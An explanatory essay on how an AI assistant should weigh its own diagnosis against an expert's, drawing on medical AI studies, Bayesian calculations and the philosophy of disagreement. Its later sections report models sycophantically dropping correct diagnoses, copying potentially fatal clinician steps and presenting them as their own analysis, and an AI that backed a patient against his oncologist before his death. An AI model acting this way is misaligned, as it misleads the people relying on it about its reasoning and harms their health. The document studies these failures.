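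Over all visits, the reviewers rated the AI's advice better in 20.8% and the physician's better in 11.3%, and rated the two equal in the rest. In 111 disagreements they gave the sides different ratings and found at least one side's advice inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI did better in 71 of these and the physician in 40, mainly for these reasons:

| Better side | Reason | Share of the 111 |
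|---|---|---|
| AI | Physician skipped useful tests or treated without good grounds | 22.8% |
| AI | Physician departed from guidelines | 16.3% |
| AI | Physician omitted an in-person referral | 15.2% |
| Physician | AI recommended the emergency department unnecessarily | 8.0% |
| Physician | Patient's story changed between the chat and the video visit | 6.2% |
| Physician | AI omitted an in-person referral | 5.9% |
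| Physician | AI's diagnosis did not fit what the physician saw on video | 4.4% |

The AI's main advantage was that it applied medical knowledge consistently. The physicians sometimes did better because they learned something that hadn't come up in the chat, such as a recent COVID-19 infection the patient mentioned only on the video call, or a burst blood vessel the physician saw in the patient's eye. An assistant should therefore take a doctor's disagreement more seriously when it is based on a new observation than when the doctor has prescribed antibiotics for what looks like a cold.

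Several facts about the study limit how far the overall score can be trusted. K Health, which makes the AI system, funded the study, and its employees extracted the data and took part in the review. Cedars-Sinai runs the clinic in a joint venture with the company. The reviewers knew which advice came from the AI, and nobody followed the patients to see who recovered. The study also covered only symptoms on which the AI had already done well, and left out 133 visits in which it had withheld its advice for lack of confidence.

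Zeltzer and colleagues compared the AI with physicians who were also remote. Both had only a partial view of the patient, so the results are weak evidence of how the AI would have done against a doctor in the room.

### Reasons to discount the expert

Professionals who examine a patient in person also make mistakes. *The Frequency of Diagnostic Errors in Outpatient Care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) estimated that about 5% of American adults, or some 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2022) estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error. The rate varies widely by disease, and emergency departments miss an estimated 1.5% of heart attacks but 17% of strokes.

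Neither a doctor's overall error rate nor an assistant's overall accuracy applies to the cases where the two disagree. Suppose the doctor is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, and the assistant disagrees with her in 10 of those cases, including 4 that she got wrong. She is then wrong in 40% of the disagreements.

An expert's opinion deserves less weight when she is working outside her specialty. A mechanic who has spent 20 years on diesel engines may know little about the battery of a hybrid. Her opinion deserves more weight if she has checked the manufacturer's manual or called someone who repairs hybrids every week. In Microsoft's test, general physicians improved from 22% to 36% when they could look things up, so part of their difficulty was not knowing enough about rare diseases.

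Sometimes the expert is present but hasn't tested anything. A mechanic who has only heard the owner's account at the counter has about as much evidence as the assistant. The Cedars-Sinai reviewers most often criticized physicians for skipping tests and treating patients without good grounds. A brief inspection can still be valuable, since someone who has heard hundreds of worn timing chains may recognize the rattle in seconds.

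### When the expert also sells the repair

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge whether he needed it, even afterwards. Darby and Karni introduced the term in 1973. A driver whose truck runs well after the shop replaces the timing chain doesn't know whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it. The mechanic who diagnoses the fault also earns money from the repair, so she has a reason to recommend more work than the truck needs.

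One way to measure how reliable experts' advice is is to send them a customer whose problem the researchers already know. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than a quarter recommended treatment, and dentists with spare time did so more often.

For *Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers with the same defect to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70 without any mention of insurance, and more than 80% higher when the customer said an insurer would pay, mainly because shops replaced parts unnecessarily and charged for too many hours.

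Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, took a car with known defects to garages and found unnecessary repairs and missed faults. A garage earns nothing from a repair it fails to recommend, so greed doesn't easily explain the missed faults, and some of the bad advice in this market is probably poor diagnosis.

Most of the dentists gave the healthy patient correct advice, so payment alone doesn't justify the truck owner's belief that shops are always trying to scam people. Whether the expert profits from the specific recommendation matters more. A mechanic who recommends a $900 repair earns more if the owner believes her. If she says a $20 connector will fix the truck while the assistant suspects the $900 part, she is arguing against her own financial interest, and her opinion should count for more.

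Payment is also more likely to distort what an expert recommends than what she reports finding. A dentist may really have seen a dark spot on a tooth and then exaggerated the need for a filling. The assistant can accept that the spot is there and still question the filling.

### What to ask the expert

The user can usually find out what the expert's opinion rests on by asking her. "The pressure was 0.4 bar and it should be above 1" is evidence that the assistant can use directly. "I see this every week" is a reason to trust her skill, but contains no new fact about this boiler. An unhelpful answer may only mean that she is busy, so the assistant shouldn't treat it as a sign of dishonesty. These questions cover most of what it needs to know:

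- What did you see, hear, feel or measure that points to this?
- Which tests have you done, and what were the results?
- What else could cause the same symptoms, and how did you rule it out?
- How often do you deal with this kind of problem?
- Have you seen the earlier photos, fault codes or test results?
- Is there a cheaper repair or a further test worth trying first?

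## Turning two conflicting opinions into one probability

An assistant that roughly knows how often an expert is right can combine her opinion with its own using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is her diagnosis.

Suppose a driver finds coolant under his car and sends the assistant a photo that shows a whitish crust on a radiator hose. The assistant gives an 80% chance that the hose is leaking and a 20% chance that the water pump is. A mechanic who has the car in front of her says it's the pump. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to a rash or a boiler.

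### The odds calculation

If the assistant is right to give a leaking hose an 80% probability, then out of 1,000 cars with photos like this one, 800 have a leaking hose and 200 have a leaking pump. Suppose the mechanic has tested the pump, and that mechanics who do so blame it 85% of the time when it is leaking and 10% of the time when it isn't. They will blame the pump in 170 of the 200 cars where it is leaking and in 80 of the 800 where the hose is. Of those 250 cars, 80 have a leaking hose, so if this mechanic blames the pump, the probability of a leaking hose falls from 80% to 32%.

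Odds give the same answer faster. A chance of 80% against 20% is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of the mechanic's statement is how many times more probable the statement is if one diagnosis is true than if the other is. Here it is 85% divided by 10%, or 8.5, in favor of the pump. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The mechanic's statement counts against the hose, so for the hose the ratio is 1/8.5:

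4 × 1/8.5 ≈ 0.47

Odds of 0.47 to 1 are a probability of 0.47/1.47, or 32%.

How much the assistant should change its probability depends on the two percentages for the mechanic. These might come from repair records, but usually they will be rough estimates based on her skill, her tests and her incentives.

| Situation | Blames pump when pump is at fault | Blames pump when hose is at fault | Likelihood ratio | Chance it's the hose |
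|---|---|---|---|---|
| She tested the pump | 85% | 10% | 8.5 | 32% |
| She only looked | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| She earns more from replacing a pump | 85% | 40% | 2.1 | 65% |
| She tested the pump, but the assistant's "80%" is right only 60% of the time | 85% | 10% | 8.5 | 15% |

The mechanic who earns more from pumps catches as many bad pumps as the first mechanic, but her claim that a pump is bad has only a quarter of the likelihood ratio because she so often blames good ones. By the same figures, she blames the hose 60% of the time when the hose is at fault and 15% of the time when the pump is, a ratio of 4. Her diagnosis is therefore nearly twice as strong as evidence when she recommends the cheaper repair.

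In the last row, the assistant should have started from odds of 1.5 to 1. If it doesn't know that it is overconfident, it will tell the driver 32% when the right figure is 15%.

The calculation assumes that the hose and the pump are the only candidates, and that the mechanic's and the assistant's errors are independent given the truth. Among cars with a leaking hose, for example, the mechanic must be equally likely to blame the pump whether or not the photo has misled the assistant.

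*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) tested this calculation on pictures that both people and image classifiers had labeled. The researchers calibrated the classifier's probabilities, then multiplied them by the person's error rates, which they could estimate from as few as ten labeled pictures. In one case, a person mistook a bear for a dog. The classifier had given "bear" 86%, calibration reduced this to 78%, and the person's answer reduced it to 74%.

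On one set of pictures, people were wrong 4.62% of the time, the classifier 6.10% and the combination 2.85%. On a set of distorted pictures, the figures were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. The people were online workers looking at the same pictures as the classifier, so these results support the arithmetic but don't show how much weight to give a mechanic's inspection.

### What 80% is worth after a contradiction

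Now take any question with two possible answers. The assistant is right 80% of the time, and an independent expert is right 85% of the time whichever answer is true. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant right** | 680 | 120 |
| **Assistant wrong** | 170 | 30 |

The assistant and the expert disagree in 290 cases, and the assistant is right in 120 of those, or 41%. This is higher than the 32% above because this expert wrongly blames the pump 15% of the time, not 10%. When they agree, they are right in 680 of 710 cases, or 96%.

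So the assistant's 80% is a weighted average of 96% when the mechanic agrees and 41% when she disagrees. Once the driver reports what the mechanic said, the assistant knows which figure applies. If it repeats "80%" after she contradicts it, it is overconfident by 39 points, however well calibrated it is overall. Even if the mechanic is right only 70% of the time, her disagreement lowers the assistant's chance of being right to 63%.

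The 41% is also an average. Suppose the assistant gives its diagnosis a 95% probability in half of the cases and 65% in the other half, and is well calibrated at both levels. When the expert disagrees, the assistant is right 77% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. It should therefore keep its diagnosis in the first half and adopt the expert's in the second. The final answers would then be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the assistant alone and 85% for the expert alone.

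When there are two possible answers and the expert judges independently, the assistant's diagnosis remains more likely than the expert's only if the assistant's confidence is higher than the expert's accuracy. If the assistant said 80% every time, the best policy would be to always follow this expert, so the assistant would add nothing to her accuracy. Kerrigan and colleagues note that a weighted vote between only two predictors can never be more accurate than both, so their method relies on the classifier's confidence on each picture.

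### When the expert says how sure she is

A mechanic who says "It's the pump" could be certain or guessing. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that, under fairly general conditions, a probability that combines a model's output with a person's verdict, but not the person's confidence, isn't calibrated within the groups of cases that the person can tell apart. In their simulation of a person and a model with separate evidence, the combined probabilities were off by about 14 points on average within those groups.

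If the mechanic does give a number, the assistant can multiply its odds by hers. Suppose she has separate evidence and says she is 85% sure it's the pump. Her odds for the hose are 15 to 85, and multiplying them by the assistant's odds of 4 to 1 gives combined odds of 0.71, or a probability of 41%. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) calls this rule Upco and shows that it gives the same result as Bayes' rule if the probability that she reports a given confidence in a fault is proportional to that confidence when the fault is present, and to her remaining doubt when it is absent. A report of 90% is then nine times as probable if the fault is present as if it is absent.

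According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about objective chances. But it needs a reliable probability from that person, and people are poor at stating calibrated confidence. This is partly why Kerrigan and colleagues and Nalisnick and colleagues use people's verdicts instead.

Averaging the two probabilities works less well than multiplying the odds when people agree, though for 80% and 15% the two methods give similar results, 47.5% and 41%. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% sure of a drug dose and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at the same dose with 96% confidence. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less sure, even though her colleague agrees with her. Multiplying the odds gives 99.9%.

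Averaging opinions one at a time also makes the result depend on their order. If someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the hose is at fault averages that with one mechanic's 50%, and then averages the result with another's 80%, he ends at 60%. If he hears the mechanics in the opposite order, he ends at 52.5%. Multiplying the odds gives 63% in either order.

### When both rely on the same evidence

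The crust on the hose might come from a leak fixed last year, and it could mislead both the mechanic and the assistant. Suppose they are both wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases instead of 30, while the assistant's accuracy stays at 80% and the mechanic's at 85%. They now disagree in only 150 cases, and the assistant is right in 50 of those, or 33%. They agree in the other 850 and are right in 750 of those, or 88% instead of 96%. Shared errors therefore make agreement weaker evidence. They also make the assistant less likely to be right when the two disagree, because it is the less accurate of the two.

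When both opinions rest on the same evidence, combining them can give a wrong probability even if the assistant's own probability is right. Nalisnick and colleagues consider a model that gives the true probability for every picture, and a person who has seen only the picture. Her opinion should not change the probability. But if her verdicts are at all informative, multiplying by her error rates changes it anyway, because this counts the picture twice. The result tends to be overconfident.

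They saw signs of this when they repeated the experiment on distorted pictures and varied the classifier's calibration. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combined predictions. They then ran tests on skin lesions, with other classifiers standing in for doctors. When the simulated doctor knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated model gave the best combination. When the doctor saw the same image as the model, the worst-calibrated model gave the most accurate combination. When the doctor had both the image and the patient's details, the third-best calibrated model worked best.

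An on-site expert is most like the doctor with both, since she can usually see what the camera saw and more. Multiplying the odds treats her evidence as separate from the assistant's, so the method is doubtful in the situation where it would be most useful to an assistant.

The clearest case of this kind is an expert who has all of the assistant's evidence and more, whom Ned Hall calls a database-expert. Easwaran and colleagues' rule for this case is to adopt her probability unchanged. If the mechanic has seen the crust, tested the pump and concluded that there is a 90% chance it's the pump, the assistant should give the hose 10%, provided it trusts her reasoning. Multiplying its odds by hers would give the hose 31%, because the crust would count twice, once through the photo and again through her judgment. The 32% in the first row of the table may be too high for the same reason, if she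 noticed the crust and blamed the pump in spite of it.

Sometimes the two opinions share only general knowledge. Suppose both parties know that 60% of coolant leaks in this model of car come from the hose. The photo raises the assistant's estimate to 80%, and separate findings lower the mechanic's to 30%. Multiplying their odds gives 63%, but this counts the 60% twice. Dividing the combined odds by the shared odds of 1.5 to 1 corrects the answer to 53%.

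The driver may also collect several opinions that depend on each other. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, one person gives a claim a probability of 80% and two others each give it 60%. The two talk to each other first, and each moves to 69%. If the first person then treats their opinions as independent, he ends at 95%, which is too high. He knows that their opinions are completely coordinated, so he can count them as one, which gives the correct answer of 90%. For partly dependent opinions, Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving each one less weight, but they leave open whether any simple formula works in general.

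### When both may be wrong

The radiator itself might be leaking. With more than two possible faults, the assistant multiplies each fault's probability by how often the mechanic would blame the pump if that fault were the true one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose the assistant gave the hose an 80% chance of being at fault, the pump 5% and the radiator 15%. A mechanic who has tested the pump blames it 85% of the time when it is at fault and 10% of the time when either of the others is. After she blames the pump, the probabilities are 58% for the hose, 31% for the pump and 11% for the radiator. The hose's probability falls much less than in the two-way calculation, which gave the pump all of the remaining 20%. The bear probably stayed at 74% for a similar reason. There were 16 possible labels, so "dog" had only part of the classifier's remaining probability.

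If the assistant had given the pump a probability of 0%, no statement from the mechanic could have raised it, because any number times zero is zero. An assistant should therefore always leave some probability for faults it hasn't thought of. When an expert names one of these faults, the assistant needs to redo its list of candidates before calculating anything.

The 41% also changes if there are more than two possible answers. In 30 of the 1,000 cases, both the assistant and the expert were wrong. If they name different wrong faults in all 30, the disagreements rise from 290 to 320. The assistant is right in 37.5% of them and the expert in 53%. Neither is right in about 9%, so a driver who hears two different diagnoses can't be sure that one of them is right.

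### When the expert gives her reasons

Suppose the mechanic explains that she pressurized the cooling system and saw coolant drip from the pump's weep hole, a small opening that leaks when the seal inside has failed. The assistant can now use the likelihood ratio of the drip itself. If she would see a drip in 70% of cars with a bad pump and 2% of cars with a bad hose, the odds of a bad hose fall from 4 to 0.11, which is a probability of about 10%.

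Her verdict mostly follows from the drip, so the assistant shouldn't count it again. Multiplying by both the factor for the drip and the original 8.5 would leave the hose at about 1%, which is far too low. Her verdict may still add a little if she noticed things she didn't mention.

An expert's reasons can also make her verdict weaker evidence. If her only reason is that she replaced the pump on a similar car last week, the assistant should stay close to 80%, because that is nearly as likely to be true whether the hose or the pump is leaking on this car.

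### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers have debated the same problem, mostly for epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. A mechanic who has seen only the driver's photo might be the assistant's peer.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the equal weight view. On this view, someone who learns that an advisor disagrees should be as confident of being right as they would have been beforehand if asked to suppose that the two would disagree. If the advisor is a peer, that confidence is 50%. The principle also covers better and worse advisors, and it gives 41% for the independent expert in the 1,000 cases.

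Elga's main argument is about two friends who consider themselves equally good at judging horse races. They watch a long series of races, often disagree about the winner and never learn the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident in his own judgment each time they disagreed, he could eventually conclude from the disagreements alone that he was the better judge, which is absurd. An assistant that stayed 80% confident in its diagnosis whenever an expert contradicted it would make the same mistake. After 100 disagreements, it could conclude that it had been right in about 80 of them without checking any diagnosis against a repair.

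The equal weight view allows a person to dismiss an answer that seems absurd. In another example that Elga takes from Christensen, two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one says that each share is $28 while the other says $280. The first friend can stay confident because he knew before they did the sum that answers that seem absurd to him are usually wrong. But if the second friend finds $28 just as absurd, and each has been right about half the time in such disputes, each should give his own answer a 50% chance of being right. By this reasoning, an assistant may discount a diagnosis that looks absurd only to the extent that its past judgments of absurdity have been right.

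In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) objects that equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose one peer gives a hypothesis 80% and the other 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. Equal weight, which Kelly takes to mean splitting the difference, moves both to 50%, as if they had judged the evidence equally well. In a second case, the evidence supports 30%, but the peers say 70% and 90%. They settle on 80%, which the equal weight view implies is reasonable.

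Kelly proposes that people respond to their total evidence, which includes both the original facts and each peer's judgment of them. Someone who judged the facts correctly may then change their opinion less than someone who didn't. But an assistant that has misread a photo can be just as confident as one that has read it correctly, so it can't follow this advice simply by trusting its first reading. It can look at the photo again, which simple averaging gives it no reason to do.

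Easwaran and colleagues offer a compromise in which the peers first work out what their shared evidence supports. In their example, two weather forecasters have the same data and are sure it supports either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each is 75% confident of reading it correctly. If they read it differently, one starts at 55% and the other at 45%, and both should move to 50%. If both start at 55%, they should rise to 58%. They could never go above 60%, however many such forecasters agreed, because another reading of the same data doesn't add weather observations. A forecaster who was certain of having read the data correctly wouldn't have to move at all.

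Kelly's argument for holding firm applies only when both parties have the same evidence. If the mechanic has tested the pump and the assistant has seen only the photo, even a perfect reading of the photo uses only part of the evidence.

### Deferring to an authority

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons rather than add to them. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, quotes this principle, called preemption, and a second principle that the reason to believe an authority does not depend on what the authority believes. A driver who accepts a mechanic's diagnosis of "pump" would therefore have had the same reason to accept "hose". In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski explains that the book aims to justify belief on authority even for people who accept the modern value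 of autonomy.

The best argument for preemption, as Lange (2025) presents it in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is that if an authority reliably does better than you, mixing your own reasons with hers risks making you less accurate. In the 1,000 cases, this holds for the assistant that always says 80%, which can do no better than copy the expert and be right 85% of the time. But the assistant whose confidence varied between 95% and 65% was right 90% of the time because it sometimes overruled her. Kerrigan and colleagues' combinations, which involved real people, also made fewer errors than the more accurate party alone. So a better track record isn't enough to justify preemption when the less accurate party has useful information of its own.

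Preemption is easier to justify with a database-expert, who already has all of the assistant's evidence. If the assistant has extra evidence, Elga, like Hall, would ask what the expert would conclude if she had it too. Suppose the mechanic gives the pump a 90% chance of being at fault, but the assistant has seen the driver's month-old photo of the same hose dripping, and the mechanic hasn't. If such a photo is three times as probable when the hose is now at fault as when the pump is, her odds for the hose would rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the assistant should give the hose 25%.

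Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right, because some opinions should make us doubt the person who holds them. He would believe a weather forecaster who predicted snow, but not one who predicted that it would rain eggplants. Jennifer Lackey raises another objection in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. The problem in her title might arise at a repair shop, where a driver who has replaced all of his own reasons with the mechanic's word has no basis for noticing that she is overcharging him.

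Lange rejects preemption and treats an authority's view as one reason among others, though a strong one. He is writing about people who defer to AI, and he says they should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it.
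- The person has reasons that the AI probably didn't consider.

A mechanic who has tested the pump and contradicts the assistant meets the third condition and probably the fourth. Under Lange's rule, the driver should therefore stop deferring to the assistant, at least for now. Applied in reverse, the rule implies that the assistant should defer to the mechanic by default, but reconsider if she is working outside her trade or hasn't seen the month-old photo.

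The odds calculation also treats the mechanic's opinion as one reason among others. Full deference is right only when her judgment already includes everything the assistant knows, which can vary from car to car. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that when the person has information the model lacks, a rule for deferring based only on the model's input generally can't make the best choice in every case. For example, two drivers may send identical photos of a crusted hose when one mechanic has seen the pump dripping and the other hasn't lifted the hood. From the photos alone, the assistant would have to treat both mechanics alike.

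## Changing a diagnosis for evidence, not authority

The odds calculation shows how much an expert's statement should change an assistant's estimate. Real models often change their estimates by much more or less than this. Some drop almost any diagnosis when a clinician argues against it, and others keep almost any diagnosis, right or wrong.

Researchers measure resilience and corrigibility separately. Resilience is the share of initially correct diagnoses that a model keeps after hearing an argument for a wrong one. Corrigibility is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that it corrects after hearing an argument for the right one. An assistant needs both because, when a mechanic contradicts its diagnosis, either of them could be right.

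### How a clinician's notes change a model's answer

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test, reported in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering.

Each model first received only the written case and had to list the likely diagnoses and next steps. In a second condition, it also received a good clinician's notes, which included the correct diagnosis in a list of possible ones. In a third, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the clinician's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. Whenever they provided notes, the researchers instructed the model to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

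Good notes raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and all 21 configurations improved. Misleading notes lowered it by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

The good notes contained the answer, so a model could improve just by copying the list. Models did copy, despite their instructions, and the share of answers with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The misleading notes only left the answer out and never argued against it. The results therefore don't show that clinicians' input does four times as much good as harm.

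The models copied dangerous advice too. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated at least once 78% of the next steps that clinicians had rated potentially fatal, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%. The models presented these steps as their own analysis, so a reader couldn't have told that they came from the clinician. A user who asks an assistant to check a doctor's plan may therefore get part of that plan back and take it for a second opinion.

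### When the clinician argues

Lopez and colleagues then had a clinician argue with the models. In runs where the model had listed the correct diagnosis, they asked it to pick the most likely diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had picked wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had picked correctly.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong |
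|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o's perfect corrigibility doesn't show good judgment, because the model gave in to nearly everyone. It switched in 78.5% of cases even when the clinician proposed a diagnosis that no expert would have listed. More reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to change its diagnosis, whether the argument was good or bad. With reasoning, it resisted almost all the bad arguments but also rejected nearly three quarters of the good ones. A model that judged arguments well would show a large gap between the two columns, and the gap in this table is largest for GPT-5 without reasoning.

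Models also differed in how they responded to reasons. When the clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning switched to it in 45.7% of cases, compared with 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often when given reasons (42.9%) than when given only an assertion (73.9%). Claude Opus 4.5 also switched less often when given reasons, but the difference was smaller and disappeared when it reasoned at length. Lopez and colleagues suggest that these Claude models may examine explicit reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment, though they didn't test this explanation.

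The clinician argued only from findings already in the case. A mechanic would be doing the same if she argued that the whitish crust in the driver's photo is typical of a failed pump. An assistant can check that argument against the photo, but if she reports a new finding, such as a dripping pump, it has to take her word for it.

### Why resilience alone is the wrong target

The written cases contained everything the clinician knew, so a model that dropped a correct diagnosis could have avoided the error by judging the same evidence better. An on-site expert, by contrast, usually knows more than the assistant, so her conclusion is some evidence even when she gives no reasons. An assistant that doesn't adjust its confidence at all treats her examination as worthless.

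The switching rates in the table can be used to roughly estimate the harm this does. Suppose an assistant and an expert disagree in 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. If the expert is the independent one who is right 85% of the time, the assistant's initial diagnosis is right in 41 of the 100 cases. If the expert is much weaker, it might be right in 80.

| Model | Right after the argument, if it starts at 41 | Right after the argument, if it starts at 80 |
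|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 22 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 73 | 61 |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning | 54 | 80 |

GPT-4o, for example, keeps only 1 of its 41 correct diagnoses but corrects all 59 wrong ones, so it ends with 60 correct. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, by far the most resilient of these models, does worst against the good expert and best against the weak one. These totals assume that models would switch as often with a real expert as they did in the test, which nobody has checked.

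Many tests of whether a model resists wrong advice can't detect excessive stubbornness, because they use only questions the model first answered correctly and then give it only wrong advice. A model that ignored every expert would get a perfect score. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) built their main test this way in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, but they separately tested whether models revise wrong diagnoses when given valid new evidence.

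### How much a title counts

The effect of a title or rank is easiest to see when everything else stays the same. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,035 medical cases, then a wrong diagnosis from either experienced clinicians or neighbors with no medical training. Every model was less accurate after hearing from the clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. In a stricter check on GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source, accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbors.

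A model should give clinicians more weight than neighbors, but models sometimes deferred to clinicians far too much. Med42-8B, a small model trained for medicine, diagnosed 48.8% of medical exam cases correctly without advice, but only 7.7% after wrong advice from clinicians. That much deference would make sense only if clinicians were almost never wrong.

Fang and colleagues also described panels of five clinicians who disagreed. GPT-5-mini was right in 62.4% of cases when one clinician was on the correct side, 74.4% with two, 83.2% with three and 90.0% with four. It thus treated each vote as evidence, although no clinical finding had changed.

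This is roughly how votes should work. If five clinicians judge independently between two diagnoses and each is right 70% of the time, a four-to-one split makes the majority's diagnosis about 93% likely. A model that sides with four clinicians against one is therefore behaving sensibly, even though the researchers had arranged for the four to be wrong. Votes should count for less when the clinicians have read each other's notes.

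Models don't always weigh users' claimed roles by expertise. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five open models, in which users made false medical claims. When a user challenged an answer the model had already given, the odds of the model giving in were 2.62 times as high if the user claimed to be a physician rather than a layperson, 2.19 times as high for a medical student, and only 1.23 times as high for a nurse. It is hard to see why a student's word should count for so much more than a nurse's. Still, the models gave in to claimed physicians in only 9% of these trials, and to laypeople in 5%.

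Rank can lead an assistant to abandon far more correct diagnoses when the person persists. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4o abandoned 96% of its correct diagnoses after three rounds of pressure from a supposed chief of medicine, compared with 16% when the user only asked it to check its answer. The chief's opinion deserves some weight the first time, but repeating it adds no evidence.

These findings about rank all come from medicine, and the title "head mechanic" may sway a model less than "chief of medicine" does. In any trade, though, a title should affect the assistant's diagnosis only as far as it indicates how often people who hold it are right.

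### Disagreement without a reason, and newer models

An AI model can change its diagnosis when a patient expresses doubt without giving an argument or suggesting another condition. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases and then respond to three rounds of comments from a simulated patient who added no new symptoms. When the patient only voiced mild doubt, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. Across the patients who proposed a specific condition, the models changed it in about 43% of conversations, and just over half of those changes were to the condition the patient had named.

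High confidence did little to stop models from giving up a diagnosis when the patient disagreed. Of the diagnoses they had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence, MedGemma-27B gave up 27% after bare disagreement and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 94%. When the patient asked a neutral question instead, seven of the nine models gave up at most 11.4% of such diagnoses.

The nine models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both much newer than the models in the study by Lopez and colleagues. When the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis that resembled the right one, Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and Luna in 15.7%. But Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of these conversations and Luna in 41.5%, often to a third condition that nobody had proposed. When the patient claimed to have a made-up disease, Sonnet 5 never adopted it and Luna did in 2.8% of conversations. Manoranjan and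 colleagues had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so they might change their diagnoses less often with it on.

It is strange for an assistant to respond to "I'm not sure that's right" by switching to a third diagnosis. The patient's doubt is slight evidence against the first diagnosis, but it doesn't favor any particular alternative. The switch may be justified if the assistant rereads the case and notices something it had missed, but otherwise it has no reason to prefer the new diagnosis.

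A single sycophancy score hides differences in how models respond to different kinds of objection. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on moral judgments and arithmetic, comparing each reply with one from the same conversation without the user's objection. On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. The mild dispute had the larger effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither had much effect on Opus 5.

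Sonnet 5 seems steadier here than in the medical test, where disagreement alone changed its list of diagnoses a great deal. This might be because the moral test had only two possible verdicts and one objection from the user, while the medical test involved ranking five diagnoses and included three objections.

Huang and Zhang also found that models shifted their answers much more on questions where those answers varied from run to run. This is justified to some extent, because a statement with a likelihood ratio of 4 against a diagnosis lowers its probability from 50% to 20%, but from 99% only to 96%. Sonnet 5 shifted well beyond what this justifies. On its ten most uncertain moral questions, an opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by about 92 percentage points. In arithmetic, where there is a correct answer, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself,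 while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work. Counting changed answers alone would not distinguish these two models.

### When the user wants the expert to be wrong

An AI that sides with a user against an expert can seem to be standing by its diagnosis when it is being sycophantic. Manoranjan and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report about Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukemia who became convinced through an AI that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment. Two doctors who had written a study the AI cited told his son that the AI was wrong. Riley relented too late and died of his cancer.

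In Riley's case, the AI contradicted an oncologist over several weeks while agreeing with its user. Such an AI might still score well on a test of resisting pressure from clinicians. An assistant therefore has to watch for pressure from both the clinician and the user, and the user's may be harder to notice because he is the one describing the case.

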